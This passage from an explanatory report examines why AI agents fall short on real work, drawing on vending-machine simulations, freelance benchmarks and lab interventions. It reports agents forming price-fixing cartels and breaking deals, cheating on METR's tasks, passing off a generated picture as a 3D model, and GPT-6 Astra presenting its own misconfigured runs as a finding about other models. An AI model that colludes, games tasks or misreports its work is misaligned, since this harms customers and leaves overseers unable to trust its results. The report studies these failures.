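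An agent that gets 99.9% of messages right has only a 5% chance of reaching 3,000 messages without an error. Agents can still survive a year in business because most mistakes lose some money without bankrupting them. Making a good profit is harder. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, far more than any model earned when the second version came out. Andon Labs thought models were getting better at staying coherent but still lacked some of the analytical skills they needed.

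In a newer test, three agents ran competing vending machines on the same simulated street and could email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. The $11,182 is not comparable with the $63,000 because competition reduces what each machine can earn.

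A stronger model does not always do better. Fable 5 underperformed on Vending-Bench and formed price-fixing cartels in most runs, according to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*. Andon Labs also has agents managing physical shops. One of them, Mona, made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, but sales alone don't show whether a shop is profitable.

The cause of the problems has changed since the first shop. Early agents gave away money and lost track of what they were doing. Agents in the latest simulations can pursue profit for a simulated year, but some do it in ways that would be illegal in a real business.

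### Sorting the failures by cause

Missing information and tools cause some failures. At OpenAI, researchers may give agents ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and the agents' tools can malfunction. Naam's estimate of 16 minutes already allows for these problems, and adjusting for them did not change the overall conclusion much. Missing access can explain few of the failures on the Remote Labor Index, because agents received the client's files and the professional software. They often could not use that software well, and more access would not help with that. The Center for AI Safety considers using such software one of their weakest skills.

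Lost memory explains little of the shortfall in these tests, but most of them are poorly suited to measuring how much memory matters. For example, an agent doing a freelance project with all its files attached does not need to remember what the client disliked last month. Memory made a very large difference in ARC Prize's games and may make a large difference in jobs that last for months, but none of the tests of real work described here measures that effect.

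Poor judgment is the best-documented cause. In a pilot experiment for Epoch, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, although its own setup contained all the information it needed to catch the mistake. OpenAI's researchers likewise think people are still better at choosing which ideas to pursue. They credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae. For GPT-6.2 Astra, however, one researcher said Codex had contributed key insights. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants.

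Better software can make up for some poor judgment. The critic in the Remote Labor Index improved results by finding flaws that the first agent had missed. If the same model plays both roles, it must already have been able to recognize those flaws and needed only to be told to look for them. The Center for AI Safety does not say how much of the score came from the critic.

Many of the agents in these tests showed too little restraint, and the testers describe hardly any failures caused by refusal or excessive caution. Agents cheated on METR's tasks, passed off a generated picture as a 3D model, gave discounts too readily, or fixed prices. Such behavior may require a company to restrict what its agents can do, which will make them less useful.

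Slow adoption cannot explain any of the failures in these tests, but it could explain much of why AI has changed the wider economy so little. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks 12 signs of a transformation, and as of May 2026 seven showed no evidence of one. Another explanation, from Hong and colleagues, is that work that is 65% right still needs a person to find and fix every mistake. A company that declines to use such an agent may look slow to adopt AI when it has judged the agent correctly, so economic statistics cannot separate the two explanations.

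So poor work by the model must explain most of the 84% of freelance projects that Fable 5 failed. This looks more like ordinary weakness that better models are gradually overcoming than a sign that an essential part of intelligence is missing. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are both LLMs, and Fable 5 succeeded almost twice as often with the same kind of software, though it had a larger budget. The best automation rate also rose more than sixfold in less than a year. This pattern fits Agüera y Arcas's view that a system can be general and still not very capable. The case for a missing ability is stronger for open-ended judgment, since METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful even though models were improving quickly at checkable tasks.

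Much of the evidence doesn't allow even a rough division of failures by cause. In figures that a reader of Hong and colleagues' post cites for earlier agents on the Remote Labor Index, 45.6% of failures were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. These categories describe the delivered work but don't explain why it was bad. An incomplete animation could mean that the agent lost track of the instructions, couldn't operate the program or thought it had finished.

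OpenAI's count of interventions has the same problem. It gives equal weight to a researcher removing an obstacle, such as by giving an agent a password, and a researcher supplying judgment, such as when the agent is drawing the wrong conclusion from an experiment.
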